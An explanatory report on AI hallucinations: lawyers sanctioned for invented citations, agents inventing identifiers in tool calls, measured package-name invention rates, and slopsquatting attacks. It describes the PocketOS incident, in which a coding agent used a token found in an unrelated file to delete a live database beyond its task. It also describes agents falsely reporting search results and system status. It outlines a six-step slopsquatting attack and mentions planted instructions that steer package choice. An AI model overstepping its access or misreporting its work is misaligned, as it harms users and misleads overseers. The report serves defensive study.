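The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains the main public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 149 entries on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. The list grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025 and by about five a day after that.

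Some of this growth could come from better detection. eDiscovery Today doubts it, since people looking harder should also have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. If a judge overlooked an invented citation in 2023, there is no such decision to find later. The list therefore omits every false citation that nobody caught, or that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also covers invented quotations and arguments, so it does not show how many citations led to a real case.

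Penalties now go well beyond the $5,000 in *Mata*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the lawyer was fined and referred for professional discipline.

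Some courts are more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors.

The continued growth in cases suggests that fines have not solved the problem, though we cannot tell how many more there would have been without them. Fines are also unlikely to deter people who represent themselves and have never heard of *Mata*. Florida's Supreme Court took a different approach in May 2026, changing the state's court rules to require filers to verify that their legal authorities exist and are accurately cited. Checking accuracy matters because a citation can give a real volume and page that belong to a different case, as *Mata* and *Ex parte Lee* show. A later section covers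 how well automated citation checkers can help.

Checking also has to come after the last use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* describes a lawyer who said he had found his cases on Westlaw, then pasted the draft into a ChatGPT legal tool to improve the writing. He said the tool changed some of the citations. He had first blamed a Westlaw research tool, so his explanation deserves some caution, but it is plausible because a model asked to polish a paragraph regenerates the whole paragraph, including the volume and page numbers, and can introduce a wrong digit into a correct citation.

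## What happens when an AI agent acts on a guessed account or resource number?

AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests that a model writes in a fixed format and another program carries out. If an agent makes up a number in a tool call, the program may act on it within seconds, before anyone has read it, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation before filing a brief.

### How a guess ends up in a request

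Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to refund the customer who complained this morning. The shop's developer has given the model a description of a refund tool that requires a customer number and an amount. The model writes the tool's name and a value for each field. The program that runs the agent passes these to the payment system, which pays the refund and returns a short result to the model.

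If the agent hasn't looked up the complaint, nothing in its input determines the customer number. But the format requires digits there, so the model makes some up, as it does for the Manhattan plumber's phone number. The payment system can check that the field contains a whole number, and perhaps that the number belongs to a customer, but it has no record of which customer the owner meant.

The agent could have searched the shop's messages or asked the owner. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of research on agents' errors, explains that agents often assume they have enough information to complete a task, then omit a required value or make one up and treat the request as valid. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) adds other causes, including vague requests, poor descriptions of the fields and results from earlier tools in an unexpected format. A field labeled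 only "id", for example, could mean the number of the customer, the order or the complaint.

### How often agents invent values

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on tasks in business software, defines parameter hallucination as presenting as true an invented value, such as an ID or a web address, that has no basis in the user's request or the record of the agent's work. That record makes agents easier to investigate than chatbots. A developer can search it for a customer number and see whether the number appeared before the agent used it, whereas nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini remembered or guessed Daniel Abraham's phone number.

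*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which the developers of a system for analyzing factory data asked an agent for quality trends at the "bonding station". The agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, had access to the right data and vocabulary but made up a plausible code for the station. The database had nothing under that code, so the tool returned an empty result. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, in which the fields accepted any text, the model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers. This was a small test of one specialized system, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

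In the factory, a search for a station that didn't exist returned the same empty result as a search that found no faults. This did more harm than an error message would have, because an error showing that the station didn't exist would have given the agent a reason to try again.

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* cites earlier work in which about 44 per cent of simple requests and 48 per cent of complex ones had problems with the values in the fields. These problems may include errors other than invented values, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 43 per cent.

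Agents also recover badly from wrong values. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that choosing the wrong tool reduced agents' success rate by less than 8 per cent, because they often detected the mistake and switched tools. Errors in a tool's input fields usually reduced it by more than 12 per cent, because agents tended to accept the result and continue. Larger models handled empty fields much better, but wrong values hardly any better. We would expect this if an empty field triggers an error message, while a refund to a wrong customer number goes through as normal.

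All these tests predate the models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors. None of them shows how often an invented value belonged to somebody else.

### Numbers in sequence

Many systems number their accounts in sequence, as PubMed numbers its records. If a shop with 5,000 customers does this, customer 1042 almost certainly exists. Low numbers can be especially risky, because the first accounts often belong to the people who set up the system. In Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, user 1 is traditionally an administrator with unrestricted powers.

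GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects, gives every project, or repository, a number as well as a name. The numbers reached one billion in June 2025. *Congratulations on creating the one billionth repository on GitHub*, petercooper's discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, includes a lookup of number 1,000,000,000, which led to a live repository.

Every nine-digit number is therefore below the latest one, but some of the repositories no longer exist. GitHub hosted 630 million projects in late October 2025 and was adding 230 a minute, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). At that rate, it would have assigned about 46 million more numbers since June, bringing the total to roughly 1,046 million. About 60 per cent of those numbers would be in use (630 million of 1,046 million), a share similar to that of American phone numbers. This assumes that the 630 million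 include everything that uses up a number. The share that a stranger can open is lower, because some repositories are private.

The chance that a guessed repository number is real depends heavily on how many digits it has. If GitHub kept adding repositories at the same rate, its numbers had reached about 1.18 billion by early December 2026. About 2 per cent of ten-digit numbers would then have been assigned, compared with all of the nine-digit ones. A model that learned the format from older web pages, where the numbers have nine digits or fewer, is therefore more likely to hit a real repository than one that picks any ten digits.

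Suppose a programmer asks an agent to put a project online, and the hosting service identifies projects by number. If the agent knows the project's name but makes up a nine-digit number, the service may fetch a stranger's code and run it on the programmer's account. Most likely the programmer would just see an unfamiliar website. But the code would be running where the programmer may keep passwords, so a malicious project could do harm.

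Guessed repository numbers would be hard for an attacker to exploit, because an attacker who created 10,000 repositories would own only about one in 100,000 of the numbers issued so far. Names are easier to exploit. Spira and colleagues found that models named the wrong owner for 92 per cent of recent trending repositories, and attackers can register some of those owner names, as a later section explains.

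### Random codes and dated numbers

Other systems identify accounts and files by long random codes, such as the 36-character UUID. As with cryptocurrency addresses, a made-up code will almost never match one in use, so the agent gets an error instead of reaching a stranger's file.

Random codes don't prevent an agent from using the wrong real one. An agent that has just listed ten storage volumes has ten valid codes in its input and can copy the wrong one into a delete request. People are also unlikely to spot the mistake, because 36-character strings look much alike.

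Post numbers on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, are neither sequential nor random. The last 22 binary digits distinguish posts made in the same millisecond, and the digits before them record the time. Anyone can work out when a post was made from its number:

time in milliseconds = ⌊post number / 2^22⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

X counts time from a moment in November 2010, and the constant is that moment expressed in milliseconds since the start of 1970. Each millisecond has about 4.2 million possible post numbers. If people post 500 million times a day, they use an average of about six of those numbers per millisecond, so a number picked at random has roughly a 1 in 700,000 chance of matching a post.

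This format helped a small company catch an agent inventing posts. Dutch AI Agents' *Detecting fabricated tweet IDs from LLM agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search X for new leads on rewards for finding security flaws. Over two hours on 30 April 2026, it produced six batches of leads with post numbers and direct quotations, all invented. The software around the model indicated that the model could search X, but nobody had connected the search tool. The company caught every batch by decoding the numbers, without contacting X. Decoding can expose a supposedly new post whose number gives an old or impossible date, but a made-up number with a plausible date would pass.

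### Why permissions determine the damage

An agent can do more damage with a real identifier than with an invented one. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent took nine seconds to delete the database and its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

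The agent had run into login details that didn't match and, by Crane's account, decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It almost certainly didn't invent the volume's identifier, because Railway uses long random codes and a guess wouldn't have matched a real volume. The agent seems to have had a real code and assumed that deleting the volume was safe. Crane says it later wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken, but the confession is weak evidence of why it acted, for the same reason that the Meta assistant's apologies didn't show where the train helpline's number came from.

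The agent was able to delete the volume because it had found an access token, a key that lets a program act on a server, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS used the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. If the token had been limited to domains, the same request would have failed, whatever volume the agent named.

A server should check who is making a request and whether they have permission to take that action on that resource. If it does, it refuses the request when an agent guesses a stranger's account number. If it checks only that the requester has logged in, or doesn't check at all, a guess can open somebody else's records. In 2019 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that First American, a large American title insurer, had exposed about 885 million files this way. Anyone with a link to one document could open others by changing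 the number in the link.

Limiting an agent to its user's own resources protects strangers, but it doesn't protect the user, as PocketOS found. It also does little to protect the shop owner, whose refund agent needs access to every customer's account. Anyone can access a stranger's public GitHub repository, so a hosting service must separately check that the user meant to run it.

Payments and messages are harder to control this way, because the sender doesn't need the recipient's permission. An agent authorised to pay from a company's bank account can pay any account the bank will accept. International bank account numbers, or IBANs, contain two check digits chosen so that the whole number, after some rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. An otherwise valid IBAN with random check digits passes this test only about 1 per cent of the time. The test catches many invented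 numbers, but it wouldn't catch a real account number that the agent copied from the wrong invoice.

### Leaving less to guess

The simplest precaution is to have the agent look up a number before using it. In the refund example, the developer could require a search for the complaint and pass the customer number from the result directly to the refund tool, so that the model never writes it. A later section covers how much searching first helps when the agent still writes the identifier itself.

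If there are only a few valid values, the developer can make the agent choose from a list. The software can then assign zero probability to every token that doesn't continue an entry on the list, so the agent can't invent a station code. It could still choose the wrong station, particularly if the list contains bare codes instead of names.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a checker that sits between the model and its tools. It rejects any request that names a tool the developer hasn't registered, or whose fields don't fit the tool's description. It needs no retraining or access to the model, only the list of tools that every agent already has. This would stop an agent from calling a made-up refund tool. But if a registered refund tool accepts any whole number as a customer number, the checker would allow a refund to customer 1042 whether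 or not that customer complained.

A program could go further and apply *Agent-Diff*'s definition before acting, blocking any identifier that appears in neither the user's request nor an earlier result. This would catch most guesses, but it would also block some legitimate values that the agent had worked out. A real identifier for the wrong volume would still get through. For deletions, the hosting service could ask for both the volume's code and its name, and refuse if they didn't match.

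Developers can also give an agent a scoped credential, which permits only certain actions on certain resources. *Build a GitHub agent with Vercel Connect* (Sabic, 2026), a guide from the hosting company Vercel, describes an agent that gets a token when it runs instead of storing a permanent GitHub key. The developer can limit access to the environments that need it. If the test environment's token can't reach live data, a mistake there can destroy some test data at most. The PocketOS agent used a credential that wasn't meant for its task, so the limits must cover every credential an agent can find.

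The software can ask a person to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. The request should show what the identifier refers to, such as "live customer database, last used one minute ago", because nobody can judge a random code by looking at it. It makes sense to ask only about deletions, payments and messages to people outside the company, because people who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests soon stop reading them.

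A delay can help when nobody catches the mistake before the agent acts. When the agent made its deletion request to Railway, deletions requested that way took effect immediately and customers couldn't undo them, though Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to such requests. An email program can also hold a message for a few minutes before sending it, but once the message reaches a stranger, the sender can't reliably take it back.

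## How often do models invent software package names?

Researchers have counted invented package names more thoroughly than any other invented identifier, because the registries are public and a program can look up thousands of names in an hour. In the best recent test, about 4 to 5 per cent of the packages that general-purpose models named in answer to programming questions did not exist. The rate is much higher for small models that run on an ordinary computer. These rates do not include invented names that happen to belong to a real package.

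### From an answer to an install command

A model may write an install command or only the line of code that loads the package. In the second case, the program stops with an error on any computer that doesn't have the package, and the programmer has to find out what to install, which many will do by asking the chatbot.

In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park describes a complete web application that OpenAI's Deep Research wrote within minutes. The code failed when Park ran it, and the tool then recommended installing a missing package that turned out not to exist on PyPI. A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex can run the install command itself, so a person might not see the package name first. If the package exists, the installer also downloads any packages it depends on, and a package can run its author's code during installation.

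Counting invented names is harder in Python because the name that loads a package can differ from the name that installs it. For example, programs load the image-processing package scikit-image as "skimage". *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that bases an install command on the loading name of Google's Protocol Buffers and so names a package that PyPI doesn't have.

### The 2024 models

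Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large count of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. For the rest, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

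Only about 7 per cent of the output contained an install command, so the team also asked the models for package names directly. They gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original question and asked which packages would help. The team then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024 and counted any missing name as invented.

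The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7 per cent of cases the package did not exist. They invented 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 per cent for the 13 open models, which anyone can download. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of models. Individual rates ranged from 3.59 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71 per cent for the smallest CodeLlama model in JavaScript.

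The wording of the prompts may have raised these rates. When the team asked which packages would help with a question, they told the model to begin its reply with a package name, so it was not supposed to answer that no package was needed.

Few of the invented Python names look like typing errors. Only 13.4 per cent were within two characters of a real package's name, and 48.6 per cent were at least six characters away from any. Another 8.7 per cent were names of real JavaScript packages, and 0.17 per cent were names of deleted packages.

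To test whether invented names recur, the team took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43 per cent of the prompts and in none for 39 per cent. A name with a high probability will recur, as an earlier section explains, but the test settings also affect the result. In the main experiment, the team set the randomness almost to zero when asking the open models for package lists. If they kept that setting for the repeat test, the 43 per cent is probably higher than users would see in an ordinary chat.

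### Newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He took package names from install commands and from the lines of code that load packages.

For the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, Churilov checked the suspect names against the live registries instead of an old list. He used two kinds of lookup for each registry and repeated both at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer, so that a name registered later still counted as invented.

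The first three columns of figures give the percentage of package mentions that were invented, and the last gives the percentage of answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
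| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, a programmer who asks 20 unrelated questions of this kind has about a 50 per cent chance of getting at least one invented name.

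The open model DeepSeek V3.2 invents package names at a rate that is now within the range of the commercial models. This is a large change from 2024, but the evidence comes from a single open model. There is also some doubt about which model was tested, because DeepSeek's service labeled some responses with the name of a newer model.

It is harder to say whether the best models have improved. Churilov concludes that the five models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, and compares Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 per cent. But the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python, and its rate across both languages was 3.76 per cent. The two studies also collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got about 129,000 package mentions from GPT-4 Turbo's 38,400 code samples, while Churilov got about 30,000 from a similar number of answers by Claude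 Haiku 4.5. A model that has to list packages probably includes some it would not use in its own code.

The results for the two kinds of question also suggest that the test method affects how often models invent packages. In 2024, nearly every model did worse on the Stack Overflow questions than on the tasks written by a language model, while in 2026 all five models did better on the Stack Overflow questions. Many of these questions need no special package, so asking for one anyway could have led models to invent more names in the earlier study.

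Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) also say in *LLM Ghostbusters* that rates have not improved since the original study. This adds little evidence, because the research they cite seems to be an earlier version of Churilov's.

Both studies could also understate how often current models fail on new questions. Their questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. The results also don't show how the models released since April 2026 would perform.

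### Python and JavaScript

In 2024 the average rate of invented names was lower for Python (15.8 per cent) than for JavaScript (21.3 per cent), but all five of the newer models invented more names in Python. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are less consistent, which gives a model more ways to form a plausible but wrong name.

Part of the difference could still come from how Churilov counts. He removed names that appeared only in loading lines and that load a real package, using a table of about 1,157 common loading names. Rarer loading names are still counted as inventions, which affects Python more because its loading names often differ from its install names. Churilov argues that this confusion cannot explain the difference because the difference survived the correction, but the correction was too incomplete to rule that out.

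### Names that every model invents

All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42 per cent. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries would refuse some of the names.

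Just over half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by a single character. PyPI alone has about 857,000 packages, so a short name is bound to be close to one of them by chance.

In the 2024 study, 81 per cent of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output. The two findings are compatible, since most names can be unique to one model while a few recur across all the models.

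### What the corrections removed

Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent and listed 127 names that all five models invented. Corrections have since lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and articles that cite the earlier figures are out of date.

Churilov's corrections reduced the number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest group he removed was 189 mentions that correctly gave the name used to load a real package. Another 51 named packages that existed when the model answered but were missing from the old list, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. He also removed 11 mentions whose status he could not determine and one variant spelling.

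In the 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues partly avoided the problem with loading names because they did not collect names from loading lines. The models may still have given loading names when asked for a list of packages, and a programmer who followed that advice could have installed the wrong package.

Another possible error is counting modules that come with a programming language, such as Python's "os" and "math", as invented. They work without installation and are not on PyPI, so a simple comparison with PyPI's list would flag them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this mistake would have raised the average Python rate in their tests from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent. With one method of running the models, the difference was 9.4 percentage points.

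They conclude that earlier research overstated Python rates by as much as that, but they measured the error only in their own small models, which does not show how large it was in any earlier study. Churilov's first versions relied on the package lists from the 2024 study, and he found no built-in modules among the names he had counted as invented. Python programs load such modules constantly, so either the lists or the software he used must already have accounted for them. The 2024 rates may therefore not contain this error.

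Some of the remaining errors lower the count of invented names. Churilov's software reads only the first name in a Python install command and ignores files that list a project's packages, so it misses any invented names later in the command or in those files.

### Small models

Many programmers run small open models on their own computers to save money or keep their code private. Djire and colleagues tested eight such models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. They asked the models for useful packages and checked the names against the registries' lists from March 2026.

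The share of invented names ranged from 16.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 47.9 per cent for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Within each family, larger models had clearly lower rates. For Google's Gemma 3, the rate was 38.2 per cent with 1 billion parameters and 18.4 per cent with 4 billion. Every model did worst in either Ruby or Rust, which have smaller registries than Python and JavaScript. Neither Python nor JavaScript was consistently worse than the other.

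These rates are several times as high as those of the models in Churilov's study, and the gap is too large for differences in method to explain easily. But these rates don't show how often the small models of late 2026 would invent package names, since several of the small models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

The rates depend heavily on the test. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder model invented 13.63 per cent of its Python package names in the 2024 study and 35.6 per cent in this one, though both studies appear to have used the same model. Random sampling doesn't explain the difference, because the rate rose to 44.3 per cent when the team made the model always choose the most likely token.

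The rate also depends on the prompt. When Djire and colleagues told the models to install packages that don't exist, Mistral 7B's rate of invention in Python rose from 12.4 to 65.6 per cent. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. Their software flags suspicious package names and makes the model try again. After one retry, the answer still contained a flagged name for 0 to 10 per cent of routine tasks, but for 40 to 73 per cent of prompts designed to make the model invent names.

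### Agents that can search

Many programmers now work with agents that can search the web or look up a package before recommending it. Churilov did not test such agents, but Park did, using coding agents from 2025. He first gave 100 web development tasks to ordinary models, and most of their answers contained no invented names. The invented names appeared mostly in tasks that called for several new libraries at once, where a single answer could contain two to four of them.

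Park then chose the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand in the coding agents. The agents invented roughly half as many names. The programming tool Cursor invented even fewer when Park connected it to live documentation and web search, but it still made up a few.

The comparison probably makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The ordinary models will have been unlucky on some of the tasks where they did worst, so we would expect fewer invented names on a second attempt even without better tools. Ten tasks are also too few to give a reliable rate.

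### Wrong packages that exist

These headline rates leave out invented names that happen to match real packages. Suppose a programmer asks for a package that reads bank statements, and the model makes up a plausible name. If somebody has already used that name for a package that draws charts, the installation works and the researcher's software scores the answer as correct.

If a model invents a share r of all the package names it gives, and a share m of those inventions match real packages, then

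measured rate = r × (1 − m)

A measured rate of 4 per cent could therefore mean that the model invents 5 per cent of its package names and a fifth of those invented names match real packages, or that it invents 8 per cent and half of those match. None of these studies measures m.

The measured rate can also fall even if the model doesn't improve. PyPI had about 573,000 packages at the time of the 2024 study and about 857,000 in July 2026. If a model kept inventing the same names, more of them would now match a real package. The same would happen if attackers registered the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may already have contained such packages, so they describe their rates as lower bounds.

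Churilov's corrections give a partial view of the missing cases. They removed 161 distinct names because a package with that name already existed when the model gave its answer, leaving 2,282 names classed as invented. Some of the 161 may be recent packages that the model knew about, and others may be lucky guesses. They include 13 JavaScript names whose packages npm had already replaced with a placeholder because of malware, so a package's existence doesn't make it a good recommendation. The 161 cover only packages missing from the older lists, because a name that matched a package on those lists was never flagged as a possible invention.

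Djire and colleagues tried to measure whether the recommended packages were useful as well as real. Each task came from one package's description, and they grouped that package with the nine whose descriptions were most similar. On average, only about 15 per cent of the names the models gave were in this group of ten, although most existed. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, because a program often needs packages for several purposes and the group covers only one.

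Raj and Sahu come closest to counting how often models name a wrong package that exists. Their software flagged package names 179 times, and in 90 of those cases PyPI had a package with that name. They describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes. However, at least 54 of the 90 flags were for six names, including "PIL" and "skimage", that programs correctly use to load well-known packages. That leaves at most 36 flags for other existing packages, compared with 89 for names that PyPI didn't have.

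Even those 36 may include legitimate packages, because the software relies mainly on whether PyPI shows a maintainer and a link to GitHub, and a small but genuine project may have neither. The software would also miss well-maintained packages that do the wrong job. To find those, researchers would have to sample the real packages that models recommend and check whether each does what the programmer asked for.

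## How do attackers use invented package names, and has it happened?

When a model makes up a package name, an attacker can register that name before a programmer tries to install it. Researchers have shown that this works, and somebody has published malware under at least one invented name. But most incidents that security companies call slopsquatting involve either a harmless package or a name that nobody has shown to be a model's invention.

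### The attack step by step

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov describes the attack in six stages, following Spracklen and colleagues:

1. The attacker asks one or more models programming questions and notes the package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker registers malicious packages under those names.
3. Later, a programmer asks the same model or a similar one for help.
4. The model's answer includes one of the invented names.
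5. The programmer runs the install command, and the registry delivers the attacker's package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

The attacker needs no access to the model's developer or to the victim's computer. Anyone with an email address can open an account on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Uploading is free, so the main expense is querying the models. Churilov's experiment cost about $1,160 at list prices, or roughly 50 cents for each distinct invented name. The DeepSeek queries cost $11.11 and produced almost 40,000 answers, which mentioned nonexistent packages 1,251 times.

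The fourth stage is the least certain, because the model has to invent the same package name again. Attackers may not have to rely on chance, since Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Me, Import This* that planted instructions can also steer an agent's choice of package.

### Two older attacks

Slopsquatting resembles two older ways of getting people to install the wrong package. One is typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular name and waits for somebody to type it. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* gives the example of crossenv, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people looking for cross-env. A registry can guard against typosquatting by rejecting names that are too close to existing ones. This works less well against invented names, because many don't closely resemble any real package.

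Dependency confusion exploits the names of private packages. Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry, and their programmers' computers check both that registry and a public one. Suppose a company has version 1.2.0 of a private package, and an attacker publishes version 99.0.0 under the same name on npm. Some installers will choose the attacker's package because its version number is higher, even though the programmer typed the right name.

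The security researcher Alex Birsan made this attack famous in February 2021. According to the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, Birsan got his code into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem. Finding the private names was the slow part, and he collected them from leaked files and error messages.

Nesbitt suggests that a language model trained on leaked company code might give an attacker the name of a private package. The name would look invented to anyone who searched the public registries. If the attacker registered it there, programmers at the company that uses the real package might install the attacker's version. Nesbitt calls this speculative and had seen no documented case.

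The three attacks can produce very similar packages, so a malicious package's name is often poor evidence of what its publisher was trying to do.

### Lanyado's experiments and the origin of the word

Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described the attack in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* (2023), two years before it got its present name. He put 428 common programming questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For more than 40 of the 201 JavaScript questions and more than 80 of the 227 Python questions, the model recommended at least one package that nobody had published. He also asked for more packages after each answer, which probably led the model to invent some.

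Lanyado then registered one of the JavaScript names. His package only sent him the name of the computer that installed it and the folder it was in. When someone playing the victim asked ChatGPT a similar question, it recommended the package, and installing it ran Lanyado's code. The demonstration covered every stage of the attack, but the victim was part of the experiment.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado, by then at Lasso Security, tested whether strangers would install such a package. He had noticed "huggingface-cli" appearing repeatedly in models' installation instructions for a tool from Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The tool is real, but it comes with a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the wrong name. He also uploaded one with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from automated scanners. He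 reports that the empty "huggingface-cli" package got more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months.

It is less clear that language models caused those downloads. "Huggingface-cli" is the command people type to run the real tool, so a programmer could easily guess that the package has the same name. Lanyado also found the wrong install command in the instructions for a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba, and readers could have copied it. The nonsense package helps identify scanners, but it can't distinguish people who asked a chatbot from people who guessed or copied the name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article about the experiment, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads and also says their cause is unclear.

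The 2024 experiment also showed that the attack depends on how a programming language distributes its packages. In Go, a package's name includes the web domain or account where its code is kept. Many of the invented Go names included domains or accounts that already had owners, so an attacker could not have used those names.

The word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation in April 2025 between Nesbitt and Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing registries' records of requests for packages that don't exist, which an attacker could use to find names worth registering. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested one based on "slop", slang for poor AI output, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The original definition, which Willison (2025) quotes, covers only names that someone registers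 maliciously.

### Which reported cases fit the definition?

By that definition, a case counts as slopsquatting only if models invent the name and the package is malicious. In most of the best-known cases, at least one of these conditions is unmet or unconfirmed.

| Case | Do models invent the name? | Was the package malicious? |
|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli, 2023–24 | Yes | No, an empty test package |
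| react-codeshift, 2026 | Very probably | No, a researcher's placeholder |
| unused-imports, 2025 | Plausible, but nobody has published a test | Yes in effect, but its publisher claims it was research |
| Other PhantomRaven packages, 2025–26 | Unproven, and unlikely for some | As for unused-imports |
| npm flood, August 2026 | Probably not | Yes |
| events-channel, 2026 | Disputed | Reportedly yes |
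| An unnamed npm package in Churilov's study, 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to a malware record |

### An invented name in 237 projects

Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces the invented package name react-codeshift to 17 October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public GitHub project. Skills are files of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of these included instructions to download and run react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name combines those of two real code-rewriting tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

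Other programmers copied the project, mostly without changing the files. One user put the instructions into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated them into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, the name appeared in 237 repositories. That day Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name with a harmless package.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five. Eriksen says a new npm package that nobody wants usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and services that copy the registry, and none after that. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. That seems likely, though a few curious people could also account for those 12 downloads. An attacker who had registered the name first would have gotten few downloads, despite the 237 repositories.

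Eriksen doesn't report asking a model to produce the name again, but invention is the natural explanation because a model wrote the files. The same mistake in a human-written file would be much weaker evidence of invention. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes official instructions for a database tool that told him to run a package nobody had registered.

The model may have invented the name react-codeshift only once. People then spread it by copying the file, whereas in the usual account of slopsquatting, an invented name spreads because a model repeats it in its answers.

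### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

In October 2025, Koi Security (2025) reported 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. They looked harmless, but each one made npm fetch more code from the publisher's server during installation. The company named the campaign PhantomRaven and said its publisher had chosen names that language models invent. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found another 88, which the same publisher had uploaded between November 2025 and February 2026.

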